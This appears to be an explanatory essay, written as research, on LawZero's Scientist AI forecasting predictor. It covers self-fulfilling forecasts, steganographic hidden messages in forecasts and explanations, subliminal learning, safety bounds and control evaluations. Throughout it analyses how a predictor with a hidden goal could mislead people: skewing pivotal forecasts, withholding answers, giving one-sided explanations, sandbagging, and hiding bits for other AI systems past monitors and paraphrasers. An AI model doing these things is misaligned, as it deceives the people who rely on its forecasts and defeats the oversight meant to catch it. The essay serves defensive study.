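LawZero accepts that forecasts affect the world and tries to keep its predictor from choosing which one to announce. Bengio and colleagues train the predictor to answer questions about its own announcements, such as "what is the chance of success if the system announces 90%?" Each question has a single honest answer. Ordinary code around the predictor then looks for announcements that would still be right after people heard them. If it finds several, it chooses by written criteria that people can audit, such as the lowest predicted risk of a specified harm.

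For the startup, the predictor would report that 10%, 80% and 90% are all self-consistent, and the code would pick one. Somebody still has to choose the rule for picking, and the right rule isn't obvious. A rule that picks the prediction with the lowest risk of harm doesn't determine whether the founder should hear 10% or 90% if neither endangers anyone. But the people who wrote the rule would be making that decision openly, and others could object to it.

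The rule can also have unintended effects. If no self-consistent answer exists, Bengio and colleagues allow the code to choose the announcement that comes closest to being right. In the health agency example, if the code announces 19%, the agency doesn't run the campaign, so the real risk is 30% and the forecast is 11 points off. If it announces 20%, the agency runs the campaign, so the real risk is 5% and the forecast is 15 points off. The code would therefore announce 19%, and there would be no campaign. The guardrail might not block this answer, because if the agency would also do nothing without a forecast, the risk is 30% whether or not the system answers.

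This example shows why the rule needs testing on cases with thresholds. But the agency could avoid the problem by asking for two separate forecasts, one that assumes a campaign and one that assumes none.

The code also relies on the predictor's account of how people would react. A predictor whose hidden goal was for the startup to fail could report that announcing 80% or 90% would lead to a much lower chance of success, leaving 10% as the only answer that appeared self-consistent. The code would then announce 10%, which would come true, and nobody would see what the other announcements would have done.

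### Answering with a range

Heitzig would remove the choice altogether by having the oracle answer with a range set by a fixed rule. The rule must do more than require the real chance to fall within the announced range, because a range containing only 10% and one containing only 90% would both pass, leaving the oracle with the same choice as before. A range of 0% to 100% would also pass, but it would be useless.

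Heitzig therefore adds a stricter condition. Whichever part of the range a reader treats as the answer, the resulting chance must still lie within the full range. The oracle reports the smallest range that meets this condition. A smallest one always exists, by the Knaster–Tarski theorem, because widening the range can only add to the reactions it has to cover.

For the startup, the range can be built up one step at a time. It has to contain 40%, the chance of success if the founder takes nothing from the answer. Since the range contains 40%, she might settle on that figure, and her investors' reaction would reduce the chance to 31%, so the range has to contain 31% as well. If she settles on 31%, the chance falls to 23%. Continuing in the same way gives 17%, 14% and 12%, and the figures get closer and closer to 10%, where they stop falling. The oracle's answer is

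10% to 40%

In general, the range runs from the chance without an answer to the self-consistent answer that this process approaches. Heitzig proves this under two conditions. First, a higher forecast must never lower the real chance, and the real chance must change without jumps. Second, announcing a range must never produce a reaction that no single figure in it would produce. The second condition would fail if, for example, a wide range made investors nervous in a way that no single figure would. The method still gives an answer then, but the answer can have gaps unless the oracle has to report a single interval. In one such case, Heitzig gets everything from 10% to about 26%, plus scattered points above that.

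If the forecast has no effect on the event, the range shrinks to a single number, so ordinary questions still get a precise answer. The startup's range is much less useful. An investor who would put in money at 25% or more can't tell from "10% to 40%" whether to invest. The answer also leaves out 80% and 90%, so the founder doesn't learn that a confident forecast could have made success likely. Heitzig defends this omission by arguing that someone who starts at 40% wouldn't reach those answers. Another version of the rule includes every self-consistent answer, but it gives a range of 10% to 90%, which is too wide to be very informative.

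The fixed rule also doesn't protect against false inputs. The 80% answer is a dividing line, because the process moves up to 90% from just above it and down to 10% from just below it. Suppose the startup's chance of success without any answer were 82%. If the predictor reported this honestly, the range would be 82% to 90%. If it reported 78% instead, the range would be 10% to 78%. This four-point distortion would turn an encouraging answer into a vague and mostly discouraging one.

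Still, under this rule, a predictor would have to say something false to change the result, whereas before it only had to choose between true answers. Its claims would be hard to check, because we can observe only what happens after the answer that is announced. Heitzig lists estimating reactions to unannounced answers as an open problem. Bengio and colleagues suggest setting up small artificial cases in which predictions affect outcomes and adding the results to the training data. Testers could use similar cases to compare the predictor's claims with what people do after different announcements, but a predictor that lied only when the stakes were high would pass this test.

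## Could its answers carry hidden messages to other systems?

In the channels described so far, the predictor influences people through the meaning of its answers. It could also use steganography, which is hiding a message in details that people ignore. For example, a health agency won't care whether a forecast is 31% or 32%, but another AI system might read a message in that difference.

### What the channel needs

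To send hidden messages, the predictor must be able to vary some detail of its output without making the answer look wrong. It also needs a receiver that reads that detail, shares a code with the predictor, and can act on the message.

If only officials at the agency read the predictor's answers, it could hide a message in the spare detail, but they would be unlikely to receive it. They can act, but they don't know the code and aren't looking for one. That changes if the agency connects the predictor to a purchasing agent, an AI system that reads the forecasts and orders vaccine. The table shows what each arrangement provides for sending hidden messages.

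| Where the answers go | Reads the detail? | Shares a code? | Can act? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officials only | No | No | Yes |
| An agent from another developer | Yes | Probably not | Yes |
| An agent built on the same model | Yes | Possibly | Yes |
| The predictor itself, at a later date | Yes | Possibly | Only through its answers |
| Training data for a later model | Yes | May not need to | Depends on the model |

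A shared code is the hardest of these to get. *A Comprehensive Survey on Linguistic Steganography* (2026) notes that most methods for hiding messages in generated text require both sides to have full access to the same language model. This is an obstacle for unrelated systems but not necessarily for copies of one model, which might also arrive at the same code without communicating. However, copies running on a company's servers don't always compute the same probabilities for the same text, which can garble a message.

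### How much a bare number can carry

Suppose the evidence on some question would justify any probability from 0.30 to 0.34. The predictor can choose among five equally defensible values, and that choice carries log₂(5), or about 2.3 bits, where one bit is the information in a yes-or-no answer. Over 1,000 such answers, this comes to

1,000 × 2.32 / 8 ≈ 290 bytes

which is enough for about 50 words of English. The message costs almost no accuracy. If the honest forecast is 0.32, choosing evenly among the five values raises the expected Brier penalty by an average of only 0.0002.

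An outside program can remove most of this capacity by rounding every answer to the nearest 0.05. Then 0.30, 0.31 and 0.32 all become 0.30, while 0.33 and 0.34 become 0.35. The predictor can now choose between only two values instead of five, so each answer carries at most one bit, and 1,000 answers carry at most 125 bytes. If the defensible values run from 0.28 to 0.32, they all become 0.30 and the answer can't carry any hidden message.

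This limit assumes that the predictor gives only defensible forecasts. It could send more hidden information by moving its forecasts a full five-point step, but each move would add 0.0025 to the expected penalty, more than ten times what the original message added on average.

Rounding does little harm for most questions. It moves a two-decimal forecast by at most two percentage points and adds about 0.0002 to the expected penalty on average, which is small next to the expected penalty of 0.21 for a 30% forecast. The loss is more serious for rare events, because 2% and 0.1% both become 0%, and someone deciding whether to repair a dam needs to know which it is. Rounding can also push a forecast across a threshold, as when 18% becomes 20% and the agency starts a campaign.

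The agency could use finer steps for small probabilities, but this would restore some of the capacity for hidden messages. It would do better to have ordinary code apply the 20% rule to the exact forecast and release only the decision. The agent would then learn just one bit, which the agency meant to send.

Even one bit can be dangerous if the receiver already knows what to do with it, because it could tell an agent when to start something it had planned. Limiting how much hidden information the answers can carry therefore helps most against messages that have to convey something new.

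### The room in an explanation

Free text can hide far more information than numbers can. *LLMs can hide text in other text of the same length* (Norelli and Bronstein, 2025) shows that a program using a small open-weight model can conceal one meaningful text inside another of the same length. At that rate, a 300-word explanation could carry six times as much hidden information as 1,000 unrounded forecasts. But the program does the hiding, so the result shows how much a text can conceal without showing that a model could conceal it unaided.

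An agency that wanted only forecasts could keep the explanations away from its purchasing agent. The officials would lose nothing, since they could still read the explanations.

### What current models can do

Models can already hide short messages when someone tells them how. In *NEST*, Karpov (2026) asked 34 models to answer an everyday question while concealing a sequence of numbers in the reply. Claude Opus 4.5 did best, but it concealed the whole sequence correctly only 54% of the time with four digits, and no model succeeded with 16 or more. When each number was a single digit, it concealed sequences of eight correctly every time. Another model that checked the replies for hidden content failed to notice these messages.

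Reasoning in secret was much harder. Karpov gave five models problems that they could usually solve by writing out their working but not by answering immediately, and told them to hide the working in an answer to a different question. They solved at most 11% of the problems in any combination of model and problem type, and none in most combinations. For comparison, the models also tried writing 400 full stops before answering. They succeeded with the full stops but failed with hidden reasoning 211 times, and did the opposite 25 times.

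Karpov concludes that monitoring for this kind of hidden reasoning isn't yet necessary. But the experiments left out models whose private reasoning the testers couldn't switch off, and developers have released stronger models since. The conclusion is also less reassuring about a predictor, which could work out its message internally and would have to hide only the result. However, Karpov supplied the code, whereas a predictor with a hidden goal would need one its receiver already knew.

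The receiving system also has to be able to read the message, and a model that can write hidden messages may not be able to read them. Tailor, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond End-to-End Recovery*, collected 7,200 replies from three smaller models instructed to hide a message. In 168 cases, the message was there but the model reading the reply missed it, even though it had been given the rule for hiding it. In one comparison of three models reading the same 158 texts, Gemini 3.5 Flash recovered 157 of the messages, GPT-5.4-mini recovered 19 and Claude Haiku 4.5 recovered one.

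Gemini had written 153 of those texts itself, which fits the worry that a model can read its own hidden messages better than others can. But Gemini may be better at reading hidden messages in general, and it was partly guessing. When Tailor and colleagues changed one character of the hidden message in 58 texts, Gemini still gave the original message 44 times and the altered one only four times.

In 706 replies, almost all from Gemini, the message appeared in a form that the instructions hadn't specified, and the researchers' original checks missed it. A model can evidently depart from the code that testers gave it and still be understood, so an auditor searching for known codes may miss the one in use.

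### Measuring who can use a text

The traditional way to detect steganography, the hiding of messages in ordinary-looking text, is to compare a suspicious text with ordinary ones. This requires texts known to contain no hidden messages, which are difficult to get from a model that may be using steganography. The comparison also fails against a perfect scheme, whose output has exactly the same statistics as ordinary text.

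Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, propose looking at what readers do with the text instead. They compare a receiver, which may know the code, with a sentinel, a trusted model of similar ability that doesn't. Each one attempts a task with and without the text, and its gain is the improvement in its best achievable score. The steganographic gap is

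gap = receiver's gain − sentinel's gain

Suppose the agency suspects that the predictor's explanations carry a hidden message about which of two suppliers the purchasing agent should favour. Without the explanations, the agent and a sentinel each pick the favoured supplier 50% of the time. With them, the agent picks it 90% of the time and the sentinel 60%. The agent gains 40 points and the sentinel 10, so the gap is 30 points. Dividing the gap by the agent's gain gives a normalised gap of 0.75, which means three quarters of the useful information was available only to the agent.

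Anwar and colleagues tested this on models reading their own written reasoning, so each model was both sender and receiver. Today's models aren't good at hiding their reasoning, so the researchers had to hide it themselves. In the simplest experiment, they put varying shares of the words into cipher before showing the text to the sentinel. The normalised gap rose steadily from 0 with no words in cipher to 1 with all of them.

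In a more realistic experiment, researchers trained models to keep track of coin flips using private code words. The normalised gap was 0.92 when the sentinel knew none of the receiver's code words, 0.29 when it knew half, and close to zero when it was an identical copy of the receiver. A copy of the predictor would make a poor sentinel because it might understand the message too.

The measure can also indicate that a text carries no hidden message. The researchers trained a model to summarise loan applications in a data set where English applicants were always refused and Welsh ones always accepted. The model learned to describe the English applicants more negatively. But an ordinary model could predict the decision from the summaries just as well, with about 88% accuracy, so there was no positive gap and the bias was not hidden.

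### What the measure requires of a tester

The tester must be able to show both readers the same text and observe their responses safely, and the message must take effect before the test ends. If the purchasing agent stored an instruction and acted on it next year, the gap measured today would be zero. For a predictor, the tester must also know which system is receiving the message.

The hardest requirement to meet may be finding a suitable task, which needs known right answers and has to concern the subject of the message. In one experiment with partly enciphered text, there was almost no gap when the task was to solve a mathematics problem, because the cipher left the numbers readable. With the same text, the gap was large when the task was to spot remarks that the researchers had planted in the words. An agency that tested for tips about suppliers could miss a message about delivery dates.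 Anwar and colleagues recommend a set of tasks based on specific threats, which would help with the threats people had thought of.

A receiver could also sandbag by pretending that the text was no use to it. To close the gap exactly, it would have to match the sentinel's performance, which is difficult if it doesn't know how capable the sentinel is. A positive gap doesn't prove that the text contains a hidden message, since a weak sentinel may fail to understand an explanation that hides nothing. If the gap persists with several capable sentinels, steganography becomes more likely.

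### Paraphrasing

A separate model can rewrite each explanation before it reaches any other system. Like rounding a number, this should destroy a message that depends on the exact wording. Anwar and colleagues trained a small model to do this for the coin-flip reasoning, rewarding it for reducing the gap and penalising it if the receiver's answer changed. It almost eliminated the gap, mostly by making the hidden information clear to the sentinel. A paraphraser trained without the reward for reducing the gap didn't achieve this.

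The gap also shrank when the sentinel had more time to think, because it worked out some of the code words. Both experiments used a tiny code about a single fact, so they may be weak evidence about richer codes.

Paraphrasing an answer can remove a hidden message, but it can also remove a qualification or a step of the argument. Anwar and colleagues note that some ways of hiding messages survive paraphrasing. If the predictor encoded a message in its choice of facts, the message would probably survive, because a faithful paraphrase keeps those facts. If the paraphraser ran on the same model as the predictor, it might detect the message and reproduce it.

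### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A model can also influence another model without sending it any message. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that a model can pick up a trait from training data unrelated to that trait, an effect they called subliminal learning.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the usual subliminal learning experiment. Researchers tell a teacher model that it loves cats and have it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard any reply that contains anything besides these numbers, then train a student, usually a fresh copy of the same model, on the remaining lists. They never give the student the instruction about cats, but when they ask for its favourite animal, its answer is often "cat".

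The strength of the effect depends heavily on how researchers train the student. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) used about 25,800 lists from a teacher model with a preference for cats. A student named cats 3% of the time when training could change all its weights, but 87% of the time when training could only adjust a very small add-on to the weights. The restriction strengthened the effect, even though limiting how much a model can change is a common way to prevent side effects.

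Nief and colleagues had concluded that the effect was a fragile by-product of such add-ons, known as LoRA adapters. Feng and colleagues disagree, because the unrestricted student also acquired a strong preference when trained on 500,000 lists. But Nief and colleagues also found that the effect can weaken without the introductory instructions used in training. One student, trained on numbers from a teacher with a preference for wolves, mentioned wolves in 50% of its replies with those instructions and in only 13% with no instructions.

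### How much a shared model matters

Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between models that started from different random weights. Their theoretical explanation is that if teacher and student start from the same weights, training the student to imitate any of the teacher's outputs tends to move the student's weights toward the teacher's.

*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) tested this with small models that differed in known ways. It compared each student with controls trained on numbers from a model with no special preference. The table gives the share of students that preferred the animal more strongly than every control did, and the median rise in those students' probability of naming it.

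| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise among them |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different model families | 14% | 2.5 points |

The effect can therefore occur without a shared model, but sharing one makes it far stronger. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) offers an explanation. The teacher's preference shifts its internal activity in a particular direction, and a student trained to reproduce the teacher's numbers learns a similar shift. Part of that direction is specific to each model, so the shift transfers poorly to other models.

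The advantage of a shared model disappeared when students learned from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next word. Those students were given tens of thousands of probabilities at each step, including the ones for animal names, and removing those greatly weakened the effect. Although the predictor's answers are also probabilities, a single forecast contains much less information. The result would matter more if developers used the predictor's full output to train a cheaper version of it.

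### Transmission without intent

Nothing in these experiments suggests that the teacher was trying to influence the student. The researchers told it to love cats but didn't tell it to pass the preference on. In one test, Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's lists with random numbers, matching only how often the teacher had started a list with each number. For one family of models, the new lists still produced 40–92% of the original effect, and for another 5–36%. At least in the first family, much of the effect came from the overall mix of numbers, and no individual list had to contain a message.

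A predictor's hidden goal might therefore spread to a later model without the predictor doing anything to spread it. Nobody in these experiments tried to transfer a hidden goal or used forecasts as training data, and most of the traits were simple preferences. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that a backdoor and a tendency to hack when working as an agent also transferred, though the results were sensitive to the exact set-up.

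Removing suspicious content from the training data wouldn't be enough, because the number lists never mentioned animals. LawZero's contextualisation would label each forecast as the predictor's, but the later model would still learn from the forecasts. Building the later model on a different base would probably help more. Developers could also leave the predictor's answers out of the training data, but this gets harder once people publish them, as Bright Line Watch already does with the forecasts of commercial systems. Published forecasts would at least be only a tiny part of a later model's training data, whereas the students in these experiments learned almost entirely from their teacher.

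## Would training for accuracy alone produce a predictor that does these things?

Language models may pick up unintended goals partly because developers reward them for answers users approve of, according to LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026). Such a reward gives a model a reason to influence the people who read its answers. LawZero wants to avoid this by training a predictor only to be accurate.

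Bengio and colleagues argue that training for accuracy alone would very rarely produce a dangerous predictor. The harms they consider require either many coordinated errors or very large ones. Few predictors would make such errors by chance, even among equally inaccurate ones. Training wouldn't favour these few, because it never rewards a predictor for the effects of its answers.

### Harms that need thousands of errors

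Training changes the predictor step by step to reduce its loss, which measures how far its answers are from the honest posterior. The honest posterior is the set of probabilities that follow from the predictor's starting assumptions and data. The loss is zero only if every answer matches those probabilities.

The designers also specify a harm they want to prevent. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if its answers would raise the odds of this harm by more than a set factor, compared with a system that refused every question. Only answers that get past the guardrail count. The definition doesn't mention goals, so it includes predictors that would do this much harm by accident.

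In one of their examples, a predictor serves as the guardrail for a mental-health chatbot, and the harm is severe damage to the health of users who were well to begin with. Suppose this takes 100 harmful replies to each of 100 users, and the guardrail has to pass every one as safe. The predictor must then make 10,000 errors in the same direction. If 1% of predictors made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share that made all of them would be

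0.01^10,000 = 10^−20,000

Bengio and colleagues invented these figures to give a sense of scale. Their theorem doesn't assume that errors are independent.

### The bound

The theorem sorts predictors into loss bands, which are groups with nearly the same loss. R_shell is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, when the network's weights are still random. C_bad is a limit on how many times larger training can make the dangerous share within a band. At every step of training,

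P(dangerous predictor) ≤ C_bad × R_shell

Here is an illustration with three bands and invented numbers.

| Loss band | Dangerous share before training | Increase from training | Dangerous share after training | Chance that the trained predictor is in this band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 4 in a million | 1.5 times | 6 in a million | 10% |
| Middle | 2 in a million | 5 times | 10 in a million | 30% |
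| Low | 1 in a million | 10 times | 10 in a million | 60% |

The overall chance of a dangerous predictor is 9.6 in a million, which is the average of the shares after training, weighted by the last column. The bound is C_bad × R_shell. Here C_bad is 10 and R_shell is 4 in a million, so the bound is 40 in a million. The general proof uses the same calculation. In each band, the dangerous share after training is at most C_bad times the share before, and the share before is at most R_shell. Each band's share after training is therefore at most C_bad × R_shell, and so is their weighted average.

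The argument depends on whether the two terms are small. If training could make the dangerous share 250,000 times larger in this example, the bound would be 1 and would rule nothing out. Training makes good forecasters far more common than they would be by chance, but that doesn't affect C_bad, which compares predictors with the same loss.

Nobody has measured either term, and Bengio and colleagues say neither can be computed directly in practice. One obstacle is that a network with random weights almost never forecasts well, so researchers can't collect good random forecasters and count the dangerous ones. They could instead search for dangerous predictors within a band. Finding many would refute the claim that R_shell is small, but finding none wouldn't prove it.

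Bengio and colleagues also offer a simpler argument for readers who doubt that C_bad is small. With enough training, the predictor's answers should approach the honest posterior, and a system that gives those answers is safe if its guardrail is good enough. But acceptable risks from individual answers could add up to an unacceptable one, so designers would have to check the guardrail over the whole period of use. The argument also concerns the limit of unlimited training, which no real predictor reaches.

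### Training that ignores consequences

The main reason to expect a small C_bad is consequence-invariant training, in which the predictor is scored only against a fixed set of data that its answers can't change. LawZero illustrates the problem this is meant to solve with a footballer playing for Brazil in the World Cup who wants to predict the result. He can make sure he is right by predicting that Brazil will lose and then playing badly.

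Bengio and colleagues also give a mathematical version of this requirement. Suppose coin tosses will settle some future events. If we swapped heads and tails in every description of the future, each description would be as likely as before. Training is consequence-invariant if it treats a predictor and its mirror image under any such swap the same way. Bengio and colleagues prove that the honest posterior is its own mirror image.

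They explain what this rules out with a random walk, in which a value goes up or down by one at each step. The predictor forecasts the chance of a rise, and any forecast between 25% and 75% becomes the real chance. A predictor that wanted the value to stay near 10 could forecast 75% whenever the value was below 10 and 25% whenever it was above. All these forecasts would be correct, and they would move the value towards 10 by an average of half a step each time.

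Swapping up and down turns 5 into −5 and a rise into a fall. An invariant predictor that forecasts a 75% chance of a rise at 5 must therefore forecast a 75% chance of a fall at −5. The table compares the forecasts needed to steer towards 10 with those of an invariant predictor that makes the same forecasts above zero.

| Current value | Chance of a rise, steering towards 10 | Chance of a rise, invariant predictor |
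|---|---|---|
| −15 | 75% | 75% |
| −5 | 75% | 25% |
| 0 | 75% | 50% |
| 5 | 75% | 75% |
| 15 | 25% | 25% |

The invariant predictor pulls positive values towards 10 and negative values towards −10, so it can't bring the value to 10 from every starting point.

Bengio and colleagues note that an invariant predictor in this example can still steer towards zero, because zero is its own mirror image. They add that the strength of the protection depends on how many such swaps exist and whether the predictor's questions can express them. They call this a critical caveat but don't analyse it. In a second example, the value moves around a ring from a random starting point. Every position is then equivalent to every other, so an invariant predictor can't favour any of them. Real harms may be less symmetrical, since a disease outbreak, for example, has no obvious mirror image that is equally likely.

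The example is also about an invariant predictor, but the requirement applies only to the training process, because a real predictor's ordinary errors will break the symmetry. Invariant training is no more likely to produce a predictor that steers towards 10 than one that steers towards −10, but it could still produce either. This makes any particular hidden goal less likely if it has many mirror images, but the predictor could still have a goal.

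### How much coordinated error each channel needs

Bengio and colleagues don't apply their argument to the five channels one by one, so the comparison in this table is not theirs.

| Channel | Errors needed | Effect on the loss | How far the bound helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selective miscalibration | A few, on pivotal questions | Very small | Little, if a few errors are enough |
| Withheld answers | Exaggerated risks, or a few overcautious forecasts | Usually small | Not at all, if the result is no worse than silence |
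| Misleading explanations | None, if they only leave things out | None for omissions | Only against false probabilities |
| Choosing among self-consistent answers | None | None | Only against lies to the code that makes the choice |
| Hidden messages | Tiny changes to many answers | Almost none | A lot for long messages, little for one bit |

The health agency's predictor needed only five false answers. If 1% of predictors made each error independently, as in the chatbot example, one in ten billion would make all five. That is rare, but far more likely than 10^−20,000, and a decision that depended on one answer would need only one error. Errors on similar questions are also rarely independent. A predictor that underestimates one outbreak of a disease will probably underestimate the next, so the share that makes all five errors could be much closer to one in a hundred.

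If a predictor's errors are random, better accuracy makes harmful errors rarer. With a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the predictor would understate a 30% risk by enough to stop a campaign about 16% of the time. With a standard deviation of two points, it would do so once in 3.5 million times. This supports LawZero's claim that accuracy and safety reinforce each other.

But a predictor can have a low average loss and still answer the five questions that matter falsely, because those answers add only 0.00002 to its mean penalty over 10,000 questions. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that dangerous predictors could be more common than they expect if harmful errors barely affect the loss. Their design therefore gives questions about the specified harm a guaranteed share of the training weight. If the agency's five questions were among 100 that together had 10% of the weight, the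 false answers would add 0.0002, ten times as much. That is still very little, and designers can only give weight to questions they recognise as relevant.

The definition of danger fails to capture withholding because it uses silence as the baseline. A predictor that refuses every question can never count as dangerous. If a predictor told the safety researcher that all four of her approaches had a 10% chance, she would choose at random, as she might have done without an answer. She would be much worse off than with an honest forecast but no worse off than with silence, so by this definition the predictor has added no harm.

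The same is true of the health agency if it would do nothing without a forecast, so even an honest guardrail would let a false 10% through. The predictor would have to lie to the guardrail too only if the agency would vaccinate without one. Bengio and colleagues say that their approach assumes withholding an answer is the cautious option, and that cases where withholding is risky need separate analysis. The assumption fits LawZero's example, a question about whether a procedure would produce a deadly toxin.

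The theorem mostly doesn't cover explanations, because it defines a released answer as a probability or a refusal. An honest 18% for the town council's dam has zero loss, no matter how one-sided the reasons given with it are. False probabilities for those reasons do raise the loss, but four modest errors of this kind were enough to stop the repairs.

A predictor that chooses among self-consistent answers can steer outcomes without making any errors. In the random walk, its forecasts are equally accurate whether it steers towards 10 or −10. The audited code in LawZero's design takes this choice away from the predictor, which would then have to mislead the code. For the startup with three correct forecasts, misleading the code might take only two false answers.

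Hiding messages in spare digits also barely increases the loss, but a long message requires coordinating many answers. If each of 1,000 answers has five defensible values, the chance of spelling out one particular message at random is 1 in 5^1,000, or about 1 in 10^699. The argument from rarity is therefore strong for long messages, but much weaker for a single yes-or-no signal, which could come out right by chance half the time.

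### A goal as a by-product of training

Even if nobody rewards a predictor for having a goal, it might acquire one because goal-directed reasoning helps it predict. One reader of the LessWrong post *some reasons why a predictor wants to be a consequentialist* paraphrases it as arguing that the model that best predicts the data is likely to be a consequentialist, a system that chooses its outputs for their effects, because such systems are more general than collections of rules of thumb. Another reader objects that developers just fit a model to past observations and extrapolate, whereas the argument assumes an advanced agent trapped in a box and told to predict. The objection describes the training fairly, but it doesn't establish what kind of network the training will produce.

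If general reasoning did tend to come with goals, training could favour dangerous predictors without rewarding harmful outcomes, and C_bad could be large. Bengio and colleagues reply that a dangerous predictor's errors must form a coordinated pattern, whatever causes them, and that such patterns are rare among predictors with the same loss. Training could favour these patterns only if they happened to correlate with something that affects training, such as the slope of the loss. Researchers could test for this by checking whether features like this slope predict which networks are dangerous.

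They also argue that a hidden optimiser would either show up in the predictor's explanations or have to keep giving false answers that are consistent with each other. The predictor has no memory of earlier questions, which should make a long plan harder to carry out.

This reply may underestimate how easily a network could coordinate its errors. One internal rule, such as lowering any forecast that would trigger a vaccination campaign, could produce five false answers, so they wouldn't need five separate causes that happened to coincide. The same rule could produce 10,000 false answers without making the network more complicated. Training would probably remove a rule that caused 10,000 large errors, because they would raise the loss, but it would be much less likely to remove one that caused only five.

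### Feedback from deployment

Once people use a predictor, its answers affect the world, and developers will want to train the next version on what happened. Bengio and colleagues allow this only in a separate training run that treats the results as ordinary observations, and they don't let developers choose between versions based on what happened after release.

Companies may find this rule hard to follow. If a company drops versions whose forecasts annoy its customers, it is selecting predictors for the consequences of their forecasts, even if the training code doesn't reward those consequences. An earlier predictor can also influence later ones through ordinary observations. If a startup failed because a predictor announced a 10% chance of success, the next version will correctly learn that the startup failed and may become more pessimistic about similar ones.

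### Checking for invariance

It is also difficult to tell from a predictor's behaviour whether its training was consequence-invariant. A tester would need to find two futures that the starting assumptions treat as equivalent, describe both in questions the predictor can answer, and compare the answers. Even then, a difference might come from ordinary error.

Bengio and colleagues concede that invariance is a strong requirement and hard to certify this way. They think developers could instead design a training objective that guarantees invariance by definition, so that inspectors could examine the training method rather than the predictor's answers. They have not yet worked out exactly how the plain rule against rewarding consequences relates to the mathematical requirement, and show only that one typical way of breaking the rule would also break invariance.

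### Criticism and progress so far

*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a response to the original 2025 proposal, doubts that a system can learn what causes what without acting, because the same correlations can fit several causal explanations. A commenter replies that causes generally come before effects and that people usually describe causes correctly, so a system could learn a lot from human writing. The Scientist AI could also learn from the results of other people's experiments, though it might fall behind a system that runs its own experiments.

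The same critic argues that training on human writing brings back the risk of an AI that can play a malicious character. LawZero proposes contextualisation to address this, but its assumptions about how well that will work still need testing.

LawZero calls the result a formal case that rests on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee, and proposes experiments to test those assumptions. It is less careful in its explanation for general readers, where it writes that its training "does not produce a schemer". The theorem shows only that a dangerous predictor is unlikely if both terms are small.

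Nobody has reported training such a predictor at scale. When the podcaster Rob Wiblin interviewed Bengio in April 2026, LawZero had raised about $35 million, and building a model at the leading companies' scale would have cost billions. Wiblin mentioned critics who fear that the Scientist AI will arrive too late to matter. In November, Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* still described the system as something researchers were building.

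Bengio explains in TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans* that he plans to demonstrate the method, then persuade donors, governments or AI companies to pay for the full-scale version. He thinks scale matters because a guardrail should be at least as smart as the AI it monitors.

Early prototypes may not meet the theorem's conditions. The predictor is supposed to learn only from contextualised data, so Bengio and colleagues rule out starting from an ordinary language model. They do suggest adapting one as an experiment, which could show whether the new training improves honesty. But the prototype might keep goals it picked up in its earlier training.

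Today's commercial AI forecasters are further from the theorem's conditions, because most of them rely on language models trained partly on human approval. Developers can train such a model further on past events, where a forecast can't affect the outcome. This doesn't reward steering events, but it may not remove any habit of steering people that the model learned from the earlier training on human approval.

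## Which of these channels can a control evaluation cover?

An agency that uses one of today's AI forecasters can't count on the forecaster's training to rule out a hidden goal, but it can test how well its own safeguards would work against one. In a control evaluation, testers train or instruct a model to do harm and put this stand-in behind the safeguards meant for the real system. They then measure how much harm the stand-in does before someone catches it. The evaluation doesn't show whether the real system has a hidden goal.

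Taylor and colleagues' sandbagging audit had a similar form, and its rules are a useful guide. Each sandbagger had to score at least 10 points higher on some task when given its password, so that there was something to find. The honest models had to score within five points of the models they came from. To win, the blue team had to assign a sandbagging probability of at least 90% to every sandbagger and no more than 50% to any honest model, and support its accusations with evidence that a referee found clear. Without honest models in the test, safeguards that flagged everything would pass, but an agency that rejected every forecast to stay safe would get no use from its predictor.

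### Why the test needs a reader

Testers can often find an agent's harmful actions in a log, such as the deletion of a file. A predictor does harm only through its readers' decisions, so the test has to include a reader, and testers should count wrong decisions instead of false answers. Some false forecasts change no decision, and an honest forecast can mislead readers if its explanation is one-sided.

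If the reader is a program that applies the agency's 20% rule, testers can run the whole chain thousands of times. Officials are harder to include, because they talk to colleagues, remember past mistakes and have other sources of information. Testers could use a language model to play the officials at little expense, but the test would then measure how that model reacts.

The trust experiments by Jones and colleagues show that such tests with people are possible. Participants agreed beforehand to some deception, and the researchers explained it afterwards. That is reasonable for physics puzzles, but it would be wrong to let a stand-in mislead officials about a real outbreak. So the agency would have to use old or invented cases, which its officials might recognise or take less seriously.

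### What decides coverage

How well a test covers a channel depends partly on whether and how soon anyone knows the correct answer. It also depends on how many answers the harm takes, since each one gives the safeguards another chance to catch it. The test has to reproduce how people and institutions react, which is easy for a fixed 20% rule and very hard for a bank's depositors. If the harm depends on another system reading the answers, testers need to know which system.

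The stand-in must also be about as capable as the system people are worried about. If it is worse at identifying which questions are pivotal, the safeguards will look better than they are. This requirement applies to every channel, so it is not listed in the table.

| Channel | Correct answer known in time? | Answers the harm takes | What the test must reproduce | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
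| Repeated false forecasts that resolve quickly | Yes | Many | A decision rule | Good |
| One false forecast about the distant future | No | One | A decision rule | Poor |
| Withheld research answers | Only for solved problems | One | A researcher's choice | Partial |
| Misleading explanations | For past or invented cases | One | Readers' judgement | Partial |
| Choosing among self-consistent answers | Several answers are correct | One | A crowd or a market | Poor |
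| Hidden messages to a known system | For the tasks testers choose | One or more | That system's behaviour | Partial |
| Hidden messages to an unknown system | No | One or more | Unknown | Poor |

### False forecasts

Repeated distortion is the easiest channel for a control evaluation to cover. Testers can run the same model with and without the instruction to lie, so they know both its honest forecast and its false one. They can use questions that resolve within weeks. They can also choose questions that are pivotal for the agency, which an outside auditor may not be able to do.

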